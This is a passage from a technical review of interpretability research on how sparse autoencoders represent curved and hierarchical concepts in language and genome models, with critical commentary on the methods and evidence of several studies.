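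The comparison between two curves also appears in a different task. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct for sentences of a given number of words. Three attention heads in one layer responded more strongly as the sentence neared its end. They then gave the model several random strings of equal length. The heads' representations of the target length and of the current position lay on similar curves, with ringing. For two of the three heads, the curves lined up where position and target were about equal.

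Dunefsky and colleagues also replaced the activations at the ends of the earlier strings with those from shorter strings. The model then predicted that the next string would end at about the shorter length. In ordinary text, directions derived from the heads' outputs were active near the ends of tweets, DNA sequences and table cells. These examples suggest a general way of counting down, but the researchers selected them by hand and did not test them with interventions. Two of the three researchers had worked on the Haiku study, so this is not a fully independent replication.

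## How dictionaries break known curves into pieces

Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the character count along a single curve, but the dictionary represents it with ten features, each firing on its own stretch of the curve. Researchers call this tiling. Training favours tiling, and a circle is the simplest shape that shows why.

Take points spread evenly around a circle of radius 1, and a dictionary with n evenly spaced directions in the circle's plane. If only one feature can fire at a time, the best one for each point is the one with the nearest direction. If the angle between them is φ, the feature fires with strength cos φ and leaves a squared error of sin² φ. The nearest direction is at most π/n away, so the average error over the circle is

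½(1 − sin(2π/n) / (2π/n))

Each time the number of directions doubles, this error falls to about a quarter. It never reaches zero, so adding features always pays.

If two neighbouring features can fire together, four directions are enough to rebuild every point exactly. More directions still help under the standard loss, which penalises the sum of the feature strengths, because each point is then closer to a direction that can rebuild it almost alone.

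| Directions | Mean squared error, one feature active | Average sum of strengths, two active |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.18 | 1.27 |
| 8 | 0.05 | 1.05 |
| 16 | 0.013 | 1.01 |

*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) proves general versions of both results. For the first, suppose a concept's activations fill a patch of a sphere of radius 1 in d dimensions, and at most k features can fire, with k less than d. The number of directions the dictionary needs to reconstruct every point to within a distance ε then grows at least as fast as (1/ε) raised to the power (d − k)/k. For the circle, this power is 1, so halving ε takes about twice as many directions. For a six-dimensional concept with two active features, it takes at least four times as many. Once k reaches d, d directions are enough.

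The second proof shows that if a dictionary penalizes feature strengths and already has one direction along each axis of the concept's space, adding any direction between the axes lowers the best achievable loss. The penalty makes each axis feature fire too weakly by λ. In a plane, this leaves an error of λ along each axis, or a diagonal error of length √2·λ. A new feature on the diagonal therefore reduces the error term by √2·λ per unit of strength at first, while adding only λ to the penalty. TopK dictionaries have no such penalty, so only the first proof can apply to them, and only if a concept gets fewer active features than it has dimensions. This can happen when several concepts share the same k active features.

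### Whether tiling leaves out rarer concepts

Features that tile a common curve can't be used for anything else. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, worked out when this becomes a problem. They rank concepts by how often they occur and assume that the frequency of the i-th concept is proportional to i^−(1+α). They also assume that the loss on a concept with n features falls as n^−β. Training then amounts to dividing N features among the concepts to minimize the total loss.

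If β is larger than α, the number of concepts that get at least one feature grows in proportion to N. If β is smaller, that number grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)), so common manifolds take up an increasing share of the dictionary. In one simulation, α was 0.5, only the most common concept was a manifold, and its β was much smaller than α. A dictionary with 100 million features then represented only 3 million concepts.

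A circle is fairly harmless by this measure because the error in the calculation above falls as 1/n², so β is 2 and the gains from adding features soon become negligible. Hollow spheres with more dimensions are worse. When Michaud and colleagues trained small dictionaries on spheres of six to eight dimensions, β was only about 0.05, and the loss was still falling at 10,000 features.

They do not settle whether real dictionaries have this problem, since nobody knows the true α or β. They estimate α from two dictionaries for Gemma 2, in which firing frequency fell with rank as a power law, with exponents of −0.57 and −0.74. They read this as an α of 0.5 to 0.7, but in their formula the exponent is −(1 + α), which would make α negative.

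Two other results suggest that the problem may be mild. When the points varied in distance from the centre as well as in angle, the loss stopped improving at about 2d features, enough for both directions along each axis. The researchers consider this case more realistic, since concepts vary in intensity. They also looked for crowded directions in real dictionaries. A hundred features spaced evenly around a circle would each have a cosine similarity of 0.998 with their neighbours. In the Gemma dictionaries, few features had a neighbour nearly that close. In one dictionary where some did, the close neighbours never fired.

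### The shapes that suit each type of dictionary

Varying the distance from the centre stops a dictionary from tiling, probably because of the shape of the region in which a feature can fire. *Projecting Assumptions* derives this shape for three types of SAE. In a ReLU dictionary, a feature fires when its score exceeds a threshold, so its region is everything on one side of a flat boundary. The same is true of JumpReLU, a variant that sets all scores below a learned threshold to zero. In a TopK dictionary, a feature fires only when its score is among the k highest, so its region depends mainly on angle.

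A feature with a flat boundary at a distance of 0.9 from the centre covers 26 degrees on either side of its direction on a circle of radius 1, and 63 degrees on a circle of radius 2. It misses a circle of radius 0.5 completely. Such a feature can't mark a fixed arc of a circle whose radius varies. TopK features can mark the same angles at any radius, so the reassuring result from Michaud and colleagues, who tested only ReLU and JumpReLU dictionaries, may not carry over to TopK.

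Hindupur and colleagues tested the predictions of their region analysis on artificial data. In a plane with several clusters of points, they scored each feature by how well its firing matched one cluster, with 1 being a perfect match. ReLU and JumpReLU features scored 1 on an outlying cluster, but no more than 0.5 on a cluster that no straight line could separate from the rest. Another test used clusters with between 6 and 126 dimensions. TopK dictionaries use the same number of features, k, for every input, so they explained 80 per cent of a cluster's variance only when k was larger than the cluster's number of dimensions. The other types used more features for clusters with more dimensions.

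Hindupur and colleagues also designed an alternative, SpaDE, in which each feature is a point and fires when the activation is close to it. The features' strengths always add up to one. SpaDE matched both the outlying cluster and the difficult one perfectly.

Points work less well when an activation is the sum of several concepts. A point close to the activation for "Wednesday" in a football article represents both the day and the topic, so the dictionary would need other points for Wednesday in other contexts. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* proves that such points generally cannot lie close to the weekday curve. On activations from Llama-3.1-8B, SpaDE explained about 62 per cent of the variance, compared with roughly 85 per cent for most of the ordinary dictionaries.

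### Capture, shattering and dilution

The same study, from Goodfire, defines three ways a dictionary of directions can represent a curve. A dictionary captures a curve if a small, fixed group of features can rebuild every point on it, with no more features than the flat space around the curve has dimensions. A circle is one-dimensional but lies in a plane, so its limit is two features. In shattering, different stretches of the curve use almost entirely different features. In dilution, the sets of active features overlap from one stretch to the next, but no small group covers the whole curve.

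The researchers prove that capture is possible under three conditions. First, the dictionary must contain k features whose directions span exactly the k-dimensional space containing the curve. Second, the cosine between any two directions in the dictionary must be below 1/(2k − 1), which is one third for a circle. Third, the dictionary must reconstruct the points on the curve accurately. The k features then rebuild the curve by themselves, with an error of the same order as the dictionary's.

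The second condition excludes tiling by assumption, since eight directions evenly spaced around a circle have cosines of 0.71 with their neighbours. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect that training will produce capture. It also replaces the trained encoder with an idealised search for the best features, in which feature strengths can be negative. Strengths in an ordinary SAE can't be negative, so two features can represent only points in the wedge between their directions, and a circle around zero needs at least three features.

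To see what training produces, the team built artificial activations from 48 known shapes, six versions each of circles, spheres, doughnuts, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, discs and line segments. Each shape had its own randomly oriented subspace of a 128-dimensional space, and all had the same average size. Every activation was the sum of one point from each of four shapes. The team trained TopK dictionaries of 512 features on two million such sums, with k between 3 and 25, and measured how much of each shape's variance a few selected features could explain.

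The score was highest with k near 4. Features served several unrelated shapes when k was smaller, and many redundant features fired at each point when it was larger. The exact optimum is doubtful. The shapes need 2.6 dimensions on average, so describing four of them fully takes about ten numbers, more than a dictionary with k = 4 can provide. Another measure in the same study, the Ising couplings described below, separated the shapes most clearly when k was between about 8 and 16.

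### Curves in Llama-3.1-8B

The team then trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B: the standard type, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka. BatchTopK fixes the number of active features only on average, so some tokens can have more than others. Matryoshka dictionaries contain smaller dictionaries that must also work on their own. Each dictionary had 32,768 or 65,536 features. The prompts covered nine kinds of value, such as temperatures, ages, colours, weekdays and years.

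None of the dictionary types achieved capture. The variance explained kept rising until the number of features allowed was well above each curve's number of dimensions, and then levelled off. This result is an average over curves and dictionaries, and the researchers don't give a count for each curve. They describe it as dilution, in which the total number of features is often about ten times the number of dimensions.

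Some of the extra features may describe other things, such as the clock time that the weekday prompts also contained. Gupta and colleagues found that Llama represents the time of day separately from the weekday circle. The researchers knew exactly what each shape contributed to an activation in the artificial data, but in Llama they could only vary the prompts and treat the resulting differences as the curve.

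Individual features fired on limited ranges of the curve. Goodfire's summary of the work, *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, describes a temperature feature labelled "Cold weather and its effects" that fires at one end of the curve and a feature for extreme heat that fires at the other. For weekdays, the researchers sampled points from the space around the circle and coloured each by its most active feature. Different features were most active near different days, and their regions were defined by angle in TopK dictionaries and by flat boundaries in standard ones.

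Years fit the picture of a tiled curve less well. Most dictionaries had some features that fired on years ending in a particular digit and others that carried information about the decade. Llama's tokenizer splits a year such as 1987 into "198" and "7", and the researchers used the activation on the last token, so a feature that fires on every year ending in 7 may simply be responding to the token "7".

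### Steering along the curves

To test whether the curves affect the model's output, the team moved activations along them in small steps, from the average for one range of values to the average for the next. As they moved a prompt's activations toward higher temperatures, the probabilities of words from "freezing" to "burning" changed smoothly. The steps used principal components of the raw activations, so the results are evidence about the curves rather than the SAE features.

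Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared curved and straight paths between a model's activations. They asked Llama-3.1-8B questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages, such as "What is four days after Monday?". They averaged the layer 28 activations for each possible answer and drew a smooth curve through the averages. They then replaced the model's activation with each of 50 points between two answers, either along the curve or along a straight line.

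Along the curve from Monday to Thursday, the model's most probable answer passed through Tuesday and Wednesday. On straight paths, probability jumped between answers that were not neighbours. Near the middle of these paths, unrelated tokens were sometimes more probable than any single day.

The researchers also drew a curve through the model's average output probabilities and compared distances on the two curves. The table shows how strongly distances between outputs correlate with distances between activations, measured along the curve or in a straight line.

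| | Along the curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

The ordered answers are not very surprising, because the curve was drawn through the average activations for Tuesday and Wednesday. Passing through those points should produce those answers even if the space between them represents nothing in the model. Layer 28 is also close to the output and well after layer 18, where Feucht and colleagues found that the model computes the answer, so the correlations may mostly reflect how the last layers turn activations into probabilities.

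The failure of straight paths is more relevant to dictionaries, because amplifying a single SAE feature also moves the activation in a straight line and can easily push it off the curve. The Goodfire researchers suggest this is one reason steering with individual features is often unreliable.

### Finding the pieces from their firings

If a dictionary spreads a curve over many features, someone who doesn't already know the curve has to work out which features belong together. Joint firing is an unreliable guide, because features for different stretches of a curve may never fire together. The Goodfire team used an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets.

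The method first reduces each feature i to a value sᵢ, which is +1 if the feature is active and −1 if it isn't. It then assigns each pattern of active features a probability proportional to

exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

The first sum runs over all pairs of features and the second over single features. The number hᵢ accounts for how often feature i fires in general. The coupling Jᵢⱼ describes the direct link between features i and j. Its meaning is clearest from the odds that feature i is active when the state of every other feature is known:

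log odds = 2(hᵢ + Σ Jᵢⱼsⱼ)

Switching feature j on changes sⱼ from −1 to +1, which adds 4Jᵢⱼ to the log odds that feature i is on. A coupling of 0.5 therefore multiplies those odds by about seven, and a coupling of −0.5 divides them by about seven. If Jᵢⱼ is zero, knowing whether j is on doesn't help predict i once the states of the other features are known. The team fitted the couplings to predict each feature's state from the others as well as possible, with a penalty that keeps most couplings at zero.

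Under capture, the same features fire wherever the activation lies on the curve, so their couplings should be positive. Under shattering, each feature fires only on its own stretch of the curve, so the couplings should be negative. Dilution gives a mixture of the two. To find candidate curves, the team looked for groups of features with strong couplings, whether positive or negative. They then used PCA to check that each group's activity had only a few dimensions.

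Negative couplings are hard to measure for rare features. Two unrelated features that each fire on one token in 10,000 would coincide only about once in 100 million tokens, so never seeing them together means little. Looking only at tokens where a related, broader feature is active can help. If a general "weekday" feature is active and each day is equally common, independent features for Wednesday and Thursday would coincide once in 49 such tokens, so a complete absence of joint firings is more informative. But a negative coupling does not imply a curve, since any two mutually exclusive concepts can produce one.

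To compare the couplings with simpler measures, the researchers took the three most important features for each of the colour, weekday and temperature curves. The couplings separated the three groups clearly, as did conditional co-activation, the probability that one feature fires given that another does. The cosine between decoder directions and the correlation between feature strengths did not.

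Nine features are a small sample, and the way the team chose them may have biased the result against cosine similarity. Elsewhere in the study, the team picked features one at a time, choosing each to explain variance that the earlier ones had not. If they chose these nine the same way, they would have favoured features with different directions. Engels and colleagues found the weekday and month circles by clustering decoder directions, so cosine similarity does work for some curves.

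On a full BatchTopK dictionary, the couplings recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias, as well as a group nobody had looked for, which tracks the degree of measurement error in scientific text. The researchers still call grouping after training a workaround, because features with mixed roles blur the couplings. Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, report having little success with a similar approach on vision models.

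### Features with more than one dimension

Another option is to give each feature several directions from the start. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) calls these groups of directions blocks. The dictionary keeps the k blocks with the strongest total response, and a block that fires can use all its directions freely. One block can then represent a whole circle. Its overall strength indicates whether the concept is present, and its coordinates give the activation's position on the circle. This design suits curves that are single units in the model, though other researchers argue that the curves arise from one-dimensional features firing together.

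Blocks also make descriptions shorter. Specifying which 20 of 10,000 blocks are active takes about 205 bits, while specifying which 60 of 30,000 separate features are active takes about 620. The coordinates inside the blocks take more bits, but for DINOv3, a vision model, Fel and colleagues found that blocks still gave the shorter description overall. The best block size was two to four dimensions, and blocks with room for 16 dimensions used only about three on average.

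They also re-examined the curve detectors in InceptionV1, which Gorton and others had studied. Each neuron or SAE feature responds to a narrow range of orientations, but a single block covered all of them. Three waves, with periods of a full turn, half a turn and a third of a turn, accounted for 89 per cent of the block's variance.

Dalili and Mahdavi's subspace-aware autoencoder follows the same principle but adds a penalty when a group uses more dimensions than it needs. They prove that for a single concept spread evenly over a sphere, the best solution uses one group that spans exactly the concept's subspace. The proof does not cover activations that combine several concepts.

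For GPT-2 Small, they compared 4,096 groups of six directions with ordinary dictionaries of the same total size. In one test, they chose the unit that best detected a family of words, such as weekdays, and checked whether its activity also revealed which member was present. The ordinary dictionaries could use up to six features in this test. Another test measured absorption, in which a general feature fails to fire because a more specific one fires in its place. For the ordinary dictionaries, the table gives the best result among three types.

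| | Ordinary SAEs | Groups of six |
|---|---|---|
| Correct family member identified | 69% | 86% |
| Absorption within families (lower is better) | 46% | 24% |
| Model's predictive performance preserved | 99.7% | 98.7% |
| Firing predicted from a written explanation | 88% | 83% |

The absorption test favours groups somewhat, because it scores a whole group against individual features. The last two rows show two disadvantages of groups. Reconstruction is slightly worse, and a group that covers several related things is harder to describe in words.

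In Mistral 7B, a single group contained the months in a complete ring. When the researchers removed that group's directions from the activation, the model's probability of naming a month fell from 86 to 41 per cent. Removing random directions had no effect.

Jerpelea and Ananthram tested blocks under nearly ideal conditions, on 128 artificial concepts with known shapes. Half were straight lines and half curved, and four were present at a time. They used 256 three-dimensional blocks and allowed exactly four to fire. On average, the best-matching block explained 77 per cent of a concept's variance, even when some concepts tended to occur together. An ordinary SAE whose features they grouped afterwards reached 65 per cent with independent concepts and 59 per cent with correlated ones.

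Even so, the dictionaries split some curves between two blocks, usually with nearly perpendicular directions. Changing the number of blocks did not prevent this. A rule that stops overlapping blocks from firing together raised the share of well-recovered curves from 77 to 90 per cent, but Jerpelea and Ananthram do not fully understand why the splits occur. They found that most concepts in real vision models were spread over several blocks.

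Fixed-size blocks also cause the opposite problem by combining unrelated concepts. A three-dimensional block has room for three straight-line concepts, and some blocks contained three unrelated ones. Jerpelea and Ananthram tried mixing blocks of one, two and three dimensions, but training did not match them to the right concepts under any of the four selection rules they tested. A cloud of points inside one block therefore does not establish that the model treats its contents as a single concept.

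## Geometric tests of concept hierarchies

Blocks suit concepts whose values lie on a curve, such as the months. Other concepts are nested, such as dog within mammal and mammal within animal. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) works out what shape a hierarchy should have in a language model and reports finding it in Google's Gemma 2B, a predecessor of Gemma 2 2B. Golechha and colleagues later got much the same shape from categories of random words.

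### How a category becomes a vector

The theory concerns the last step of a language model. The final layer produces a vector λ for the text so far. Every token y in the vocabulary has a vector of its own, γ(y), called its unembedding, and the probability that y comes next is proportional to exp(λ·γ(y)). Park and colleagues rescale the token vectors:

g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) (γ(y) − average of γ)

This step, called whitening, makes the cloud of token vectors equally wide in every direction. If λ is changed in the opposite way, all the probabilities stay the same, so the model's behaviour gives no reason to prefer either version. The team chose whitening because some of its members had argued in earlier work that it makes independent concepts, such as a word's language and the sex of the person it describes, perpendicular.

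In this theory, a vector represents "animal" if adding it to λ makes animal words more probable and changes nothing else, including the balance between mammals and birds. Every animal word must therefore have the same dot product with the vector, or adding it would favour "dog" over "cat". All other words must also have the same dot product with it, which a suitable choice of origin sets to zero. The vector's length is defined as the projection of the animal words onto it.

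From this, Park and colleagues derive that the step from "animal" to "dog" (the dog vector minus the animal vector) is perpendicular to the animal vector. The step separates dogs from other animals, and adding the animal vector must not change the probability of "dog" relative to other animals. If the animal vector has length 3 and the step has length 4, the dog vector has length 5 and its cosine with the animal vector is 0.6, so the parent and child vectors point in similar directions.

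They also predict the shape of a set of alternatives, such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish. If the model can give the alternatives any combination of probabilities, their vectors form a simplex, which is a triangle for three alternatives and a tetrahedron for four.

### The tests on WordNet

WordNet, a database of English, arranges words from general to specific. Park and colleagues took 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories from it, each with at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary. They estimated each category's vector using a variant of linear discriminant analysis designed to find a direction along which the category's words have large and nearly equal projections.

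They estimated each category's vector from 70 per cent of its words and projected the held-out words onto it. The theory predicts a projection of 1 for members of the category and 0 for other words. For most noun categories, held-out members averaged close to 1 and random words close to 0. Shuffling which vector belonged to which word brought the held-out members' average close to 0. The difference between a child category's vector and its parent's had a cosine near zero with the parent's vector. Results were similar for Llama 3 8B.

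In another test, the team added the difference between the animal and plant vectors to λ. On average, this raised the log odds of animal words over plant words by 5.1 and changed the log odds of reptile words over mammal words by only −0.06. But the change for any two words is the dot product of the added vector with the difference between the words' vectors, so the test depends only on the unembeddings, not on the text. The team also tested the same words it had used to estimate the vectors. And although the average change for reptiles and mammals was small, the standard deviation was 1.2, enough to change the odds between a particular reptile and mammal about threefold.

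### The same pictures from random words

Golechha and colleagues ran the published code on other word lists, including one with five made-up categories of about 100 unrelated words each. *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, a shorter post about the same experiments, gives sample words, including "toaster", "penguin" and "submarine" from one category. On the plots, the made-up categories had the same perpendicular steps and simplices as the animals. The animal categories also had them when Golechha and colleagues replaced Gemma's unembeddings with random, untrained ones.

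Three points form a triangle unless they lie on one line, and four form a tetrahedron unless they lie in one plane. Triangles and tetrahedra are simplices, and random points in Gemma's 2,048 dimensions practically always form them. A tetrahedron of mammals, birds, reptiles and fish therefore shows only that none of the four vectors lies in the plane of the other three. Park and colleagues presented the simplex result as a main theorem in the first version of their paper but moved it to an appendix in the published version.

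Directions can also be nearly perpendicular by chance, since the cosine between two random directions in n dimensions is typically about 1/√n in size, or 0.02 for Gemma. Whitening makes this more likely by spreading the token vectors out. In a model with at least as many dimensions as tokens, whitening could make all the token vectors exactly perpendicular, and then any hierarchy would satisfy the theory.

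Golechha and colleagues illustrate this with six tokens, a to f. They declare a, b and c to be "bleggs", and a alone to be a "lant", which is a kind of blegg. If the six vectors are perpendicular and have length 1, the definition of Park and colleagues makes the blegg vector (a + b + c)/3 and the lant vector a, so

blegg·(lant − blegg) = 1/3 − 3/9 = 0

The post uses a + b + c for bleggs, which would give −2, but the argument works once the vector has the right length. Gemma has about 256,000 tokens, far more than it has dimensions, so whitening can't make all the token vectors exactly perpendicular. Golechha and colleagues argue that the result should still hold approximately.

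They also object that joy and sadness were nearly perpendicular, although opposites should point in opposite directions. This objection is less damaging, because the theory defines "joy" by contrast with all other words, so words for sadness should have zero projection on it, just as an unrelated word like "toaster" should.

### What the controls leave standing

The published paper doesn't reply directly to Golechha and colleagues, but its main text includes controls that were missing from the main text of the first version. One control replaces each category's parent with a random category. The cosine between the step and this random parent was far from zero, as geometry predicts. If c and p are perpendicular vectors of equal length, (c − p)·p is −‖p‖², so the cosine between c − p and p is −0.71. The near-perpendicularity of random directions therefore can't by itself explain why the steps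 are perpendicular to the real parents.

What can explain them is that every dog word is also an animal word. Suppose a parent category has N words with unrelated, perpendicular vectors of length 1, and n of them belong to the child. If each category's vector is the average of its words, then

parent·parent = N/N² = 1/N

child·parent = n/(nN) = 1/N

The two are equal, so the step is perpendicular to the parent whatever the words mean. The blegg example shows this, and Park and colleagues give a version of the argument in an appendix.

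To weaken the overlap, they estimated each vector from its own random 70 per cent of the category's words. With shuffled unembeddings, the cosine fell to around −0.2, while with the real ones it stayed near zero. The shuffled result is about what would be expected from averaging, since parent·parent rises to 1/(0.7N) while child·parent stays at 1/N. For a child with a third of its parent's words, this gives a cosine of −0.19.

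The real vectors of words in a category therefore share a component that random vectors lack. The held-out words are good evidence for this, because a direction fitted to some animal words also picked out others. Sibling categories such as mammals and birds are also good evidence, because their vectors had substantial cosines that vanished after shuffling. A nonsense category would presumably fail the held-out test, since "toaster" and "penguin" share nothing that would help predict "submarine".

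Exact perpendicularity is a weaker finding even with real words. If the children divide up all of the parent's words, the parent's average is the weighted average of the children's. The weighted steps from the parent to its children then sum to zero, and so do their dot products with the parent. Only the spread of the individual cosines around zero is informative. The result also depends on whitening, since the cosines were not near zero when the team only centred the unembeddings.

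The method is also limited to the final layer and to single-token words, so it can't place Babe Ruth among the baseball players. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, study such cases in the intermediate layers, using linear maps from specific concepts to general ones.

### A hierarchy from word counts

The shared component may come from the text. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, extend the mathematics of the month circle to trees. Both had worked with Karkada on the earlier study, and they use the same co-occurrence score. They found that the average score of two words falls as the number of steps between them in WordNet grows, roughly as

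f(d) = 1.967·exp(−1.235d)

Each extra step multiplies the score by about 0.29. "Tree" therefore occurs near "plant" more often than near "organism".

In a small example tree, organisms divide into plants and animals, plants into flowers and trees, and animals into birds and fish. Take a pattern that is positive for "bird", negative for "fish" and zero for the other five words. Each of those five words is equally far from "bird" and "fish", so the contributions of "bird" and "fish" to it cancel. The pattern is therefore an eigenvector of the matrix of scores, just as a wave around the year was for the months. With the fitted formula, the four largest eigenvalues for the seven words are as follows.

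| Eigenvalue | Pattern across the words |
|---|---|
| 3.47 | All seven have the same sign |
| 2.71 | Plants against animals |
| 1.80 | Flower against tree |
| 1.80 | Bird against fish |

So broad divisions come before fine ones. Nava and Wyart prove that this order holds in any regular tree, where every split produces the same number of branches, as long as the score falls with distance. WordNet's branches are irregular, so the proof applies to them only approximately.

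The researchers tested the prediction on up to 5,000 sampled 15-word trees for each starting word. They compared the leading components that the theory predicts with those of word embeddings and of Gemma 2B's unembeddings. Both matched the theory much better than they did after the researchers shuffled the words.

Nava and Wyart then built artificial word vectors from the fitted formula alone and ran Park and colleagues' test on them, including the separate 70 per cent samples. The steps from parent to child were again nearly perpendicular to the parent, and shuffling the parents removed the effect. Vectors that encode only tree distances therefore pass the test. Nava and Wyart conclude that such organisation "may be useful for function, but is not driven by it".

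The experiment shows that word counts are sufficient to produce this geometry, but not that they caused it in Gemma. As with the month circle, the theory covers only word embeddings, and the tests left out ambiguous words. Still, the result removes a reason to think the model must have a special mechanism for hierarchies.

### The tree of life in a genome model

WordNet is an outside standard, but Park and colleagues used its word lists to build the vectors that they then tested. A cleaner test would build the representation first and use the hierarchy only to check it. Evo 2, a model of DNA, offers such a case. According to Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code for all domains*, it was trained on 9.3 trillion bases from over 128,000 genomes. In *Finding the Tree of Life in Evo 2* (2025), Goodfire reported that distances between the model's representations of species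 follow the species' distances on the evolutionary tree.

*(Re)Finding A Phylogenetic Manifold In Evo2* (2026) describes the method and an independent attempt to repeat it with 2,458 species of bacteria. The researchers took stretches of 4,000 bases covering about 5 per cent of each genome and ran them through the model. They averaged the activations in layer 24 over the last 2,000 bases of each stretch, then over all the stretches, which gave one vector per species. They measured the distance between two vectors in three ways:

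- the ordinary cosine distance
- the shortest path through a network that links each species to its 27 nearest neighbours, which approximates the distance along a curved surface
- the angle between the vectors in a ten-dimensional linear projection, trained to make the angles match evolutionary distances

Evolutionary distance is the length of the branches connecting two species on a published tree of bacteria. The table shows its correlation with each measure. The cosine row gives rank correlations.

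| Distance in the model | Goodfire | Reproduction |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 0.80 | 0.11 |
| Shortest path | 0.78 | 0.38 |
| Trained projection | 0.98 | 0.50 |

The first two measures don't use the tree, so a high correlation is evidence by itself. The projection does use the tree, so its score means little unless it also works for species left out of the training. Goodfire held out about 20 per cent of the species, in whole branches of the tree. The reproduction scored the same species it had trained on, which should raise its score, but its projection explained only about 25 per cent of the variance, compared with 96 per cent for Goodfire's.

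The researchers had four and a half days for the project and suspect that their choice of species caused most of the gap. They took their species from three chunks of Evo 2's training data, which may cover the tree unevenly, and Goodfire did not publish how it chose its own. Both results show a relationship in the same direction, but its strength is unsettled.

The tree is also not a fully independent standard, because part of Evo 2's training data had taxonomic labels inserted into the DNA every 131,000 bases. The reproduction's inputs did not include these labels, but the model may have learned the classification from them during training.

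Simple statistics of DNA could also produce this pattern. Related species tend to favor the same codons, the three-letter units that specify amino acids, and to have similar proportions of the four bases. A model that tracked only these proportions would place relatives near each other. The model's distances would be evidence that it learned more than this if they matched the tree better than distances computed directly from counts of short DNA sequences.

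A model trained on sequences may not learn the evolutionary tree that relates them. *Sequence Modeling Is Not Evolutionary Reasoning* reports that existing protein language models were good at predicting missing parts of a sequence but consistently failed to recover evolutionary relationships on its benchmark. The paper's own model, trained directly on 3,000 evolutionary trees, did 13 per cent better at reconstructing trees than the next best.

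### Dictionaries built for hierarchies

Park and colleagues conclude that sparse autoencoder features for "animal", "mammal" and "bird" would have overlapping directions and be hard to separate. They say that a feature for "animal" and features for the steps from "animal" to "mammal" and from "animal" to "bird" would be clearly distinct and just as easy to interpret.

Ordinary training discourages the second arrangement. In the earlier example, the dog vector is the sum of an animal part of length 3 and a perpendicular step of length 4. Rebuilding it takes either two separate features with a total strength of 7 or a single feature that points straight at "dog" with a strength of 5. Both a penalty on feature strengths and a limit on the number of active features therefore favour the single feature. "Dog" can then be rebuilt without the animal feature firing, which is a case of absorption.

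*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) presents a dictionary that chooses its features one at a time, using an older algorithm called matching pursuit. At each step, the algorithm finds the direction d that best matches what remains of the activation, r, and subtracts that part:

r ← r − (d·r)d

An ordinary encoder scores every feature against the whole activation. Suppose the features for two related dog breeds have a cosine similarity of 0.8, and the activation has length 1 and points exactly along one of them. If the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder, the other feature scores 0.8 and may fire too, unless a threshold suppresses it. With matching pursuit, subtracting the first feature leaves nothing, so the other scores zero. A matching pursuit dictionary can therefore hold many similar sibling features without them firing together by mistake.

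However, the algorithm takes the largest match first, whether that is a parent or a child. If the dictionary contains the animal direction and the step to "dog", the algorithm picks the step first, because 4 is more than 3. If the dictionary also contains the merged dog direction, the algorithm picks that and stops. Whether a hierarchy appears therefore depends on which directions training produces.

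The method itself also produces part of the expected geometry. Subtracting (d·r)d leaves a remainder perpendicular to d, for any activation and any d, including random ones. Later features have to match that remainder, which favours directions perpendicular to the earlier choice. So perpendicular steps between the levels of such a dictionary would be even weaker evidence about the model than they were in the WordNet test.

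Matryoshka dictionaries favour broad features more directly, because a feature for "animal" helps their small core dictionary with many more tokens than a feature for "dog" does. The outer features can then add detail. But the core would fill up with the most common concepts even if no concepts were related, so a core feature and an outer feature are not necessarily parent and child. For example, "animal" could be in the core and "violin" outside it.

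Better evidence for a hierarchy would come from how the features fire. On text that the dictionary did not train on, a "dog" feature should fire almost only where the "animal" feature does. Such pairs should also match a source such as WordNet more often than random pairs with the same firing rates. Even then, the hierarchy might come from the text. According to Nava and Wyart, broad divisions account for more variance than fine ones in plain word embeddings. A dictionary trained on those embeddings might therefore also put the broad features first. Training the same dictionary design on word embeddings and on the model's activations would show how much the model adds.

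## What stays the same when the dictionary is retrained

Two dictionaries trained on the same activations often have different features, and some of the differences follow a pattern. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues reported feature splitting, for example in base64 features. In 2024, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues described absorption, in which a specific feature fires in place of a general one on some tokens. *C²R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a feature for words starting with "s" that fails to fire on "short" because a feature for that word already includes its first letter. Comparing dictionaries of different sizes reveals splitting, but absorption is harder to notice because the general feature looks right on every token where it fires.

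### How absorption hides nested concepts

Suppose 100 of 10,000 tokens start with "s", and 20 of those are the word "short". Without absorption, the s-feature fires on all 100 tokens and the "short" feature on 20 of them. With full absorption, the s-feature fires only on the other 80, so the two features never fire together. The table shows how this changes the co-activation measures. The last row assumes that the first letter and the rest of what "short" represents have perpendicular directions and equal strength.

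| | Without absorption | With absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens on which both fire | 20 | 0 |
| Jaccard similarity | 0.20 | 0 |
| Overlap coefficient | 1 | 0 |
| Phi | 0.45 | −0.004 |
| Pointwise mutual information | 6.6 bits | minus infinity |
| Cosine of decoder directions | 0 | 0.71 |

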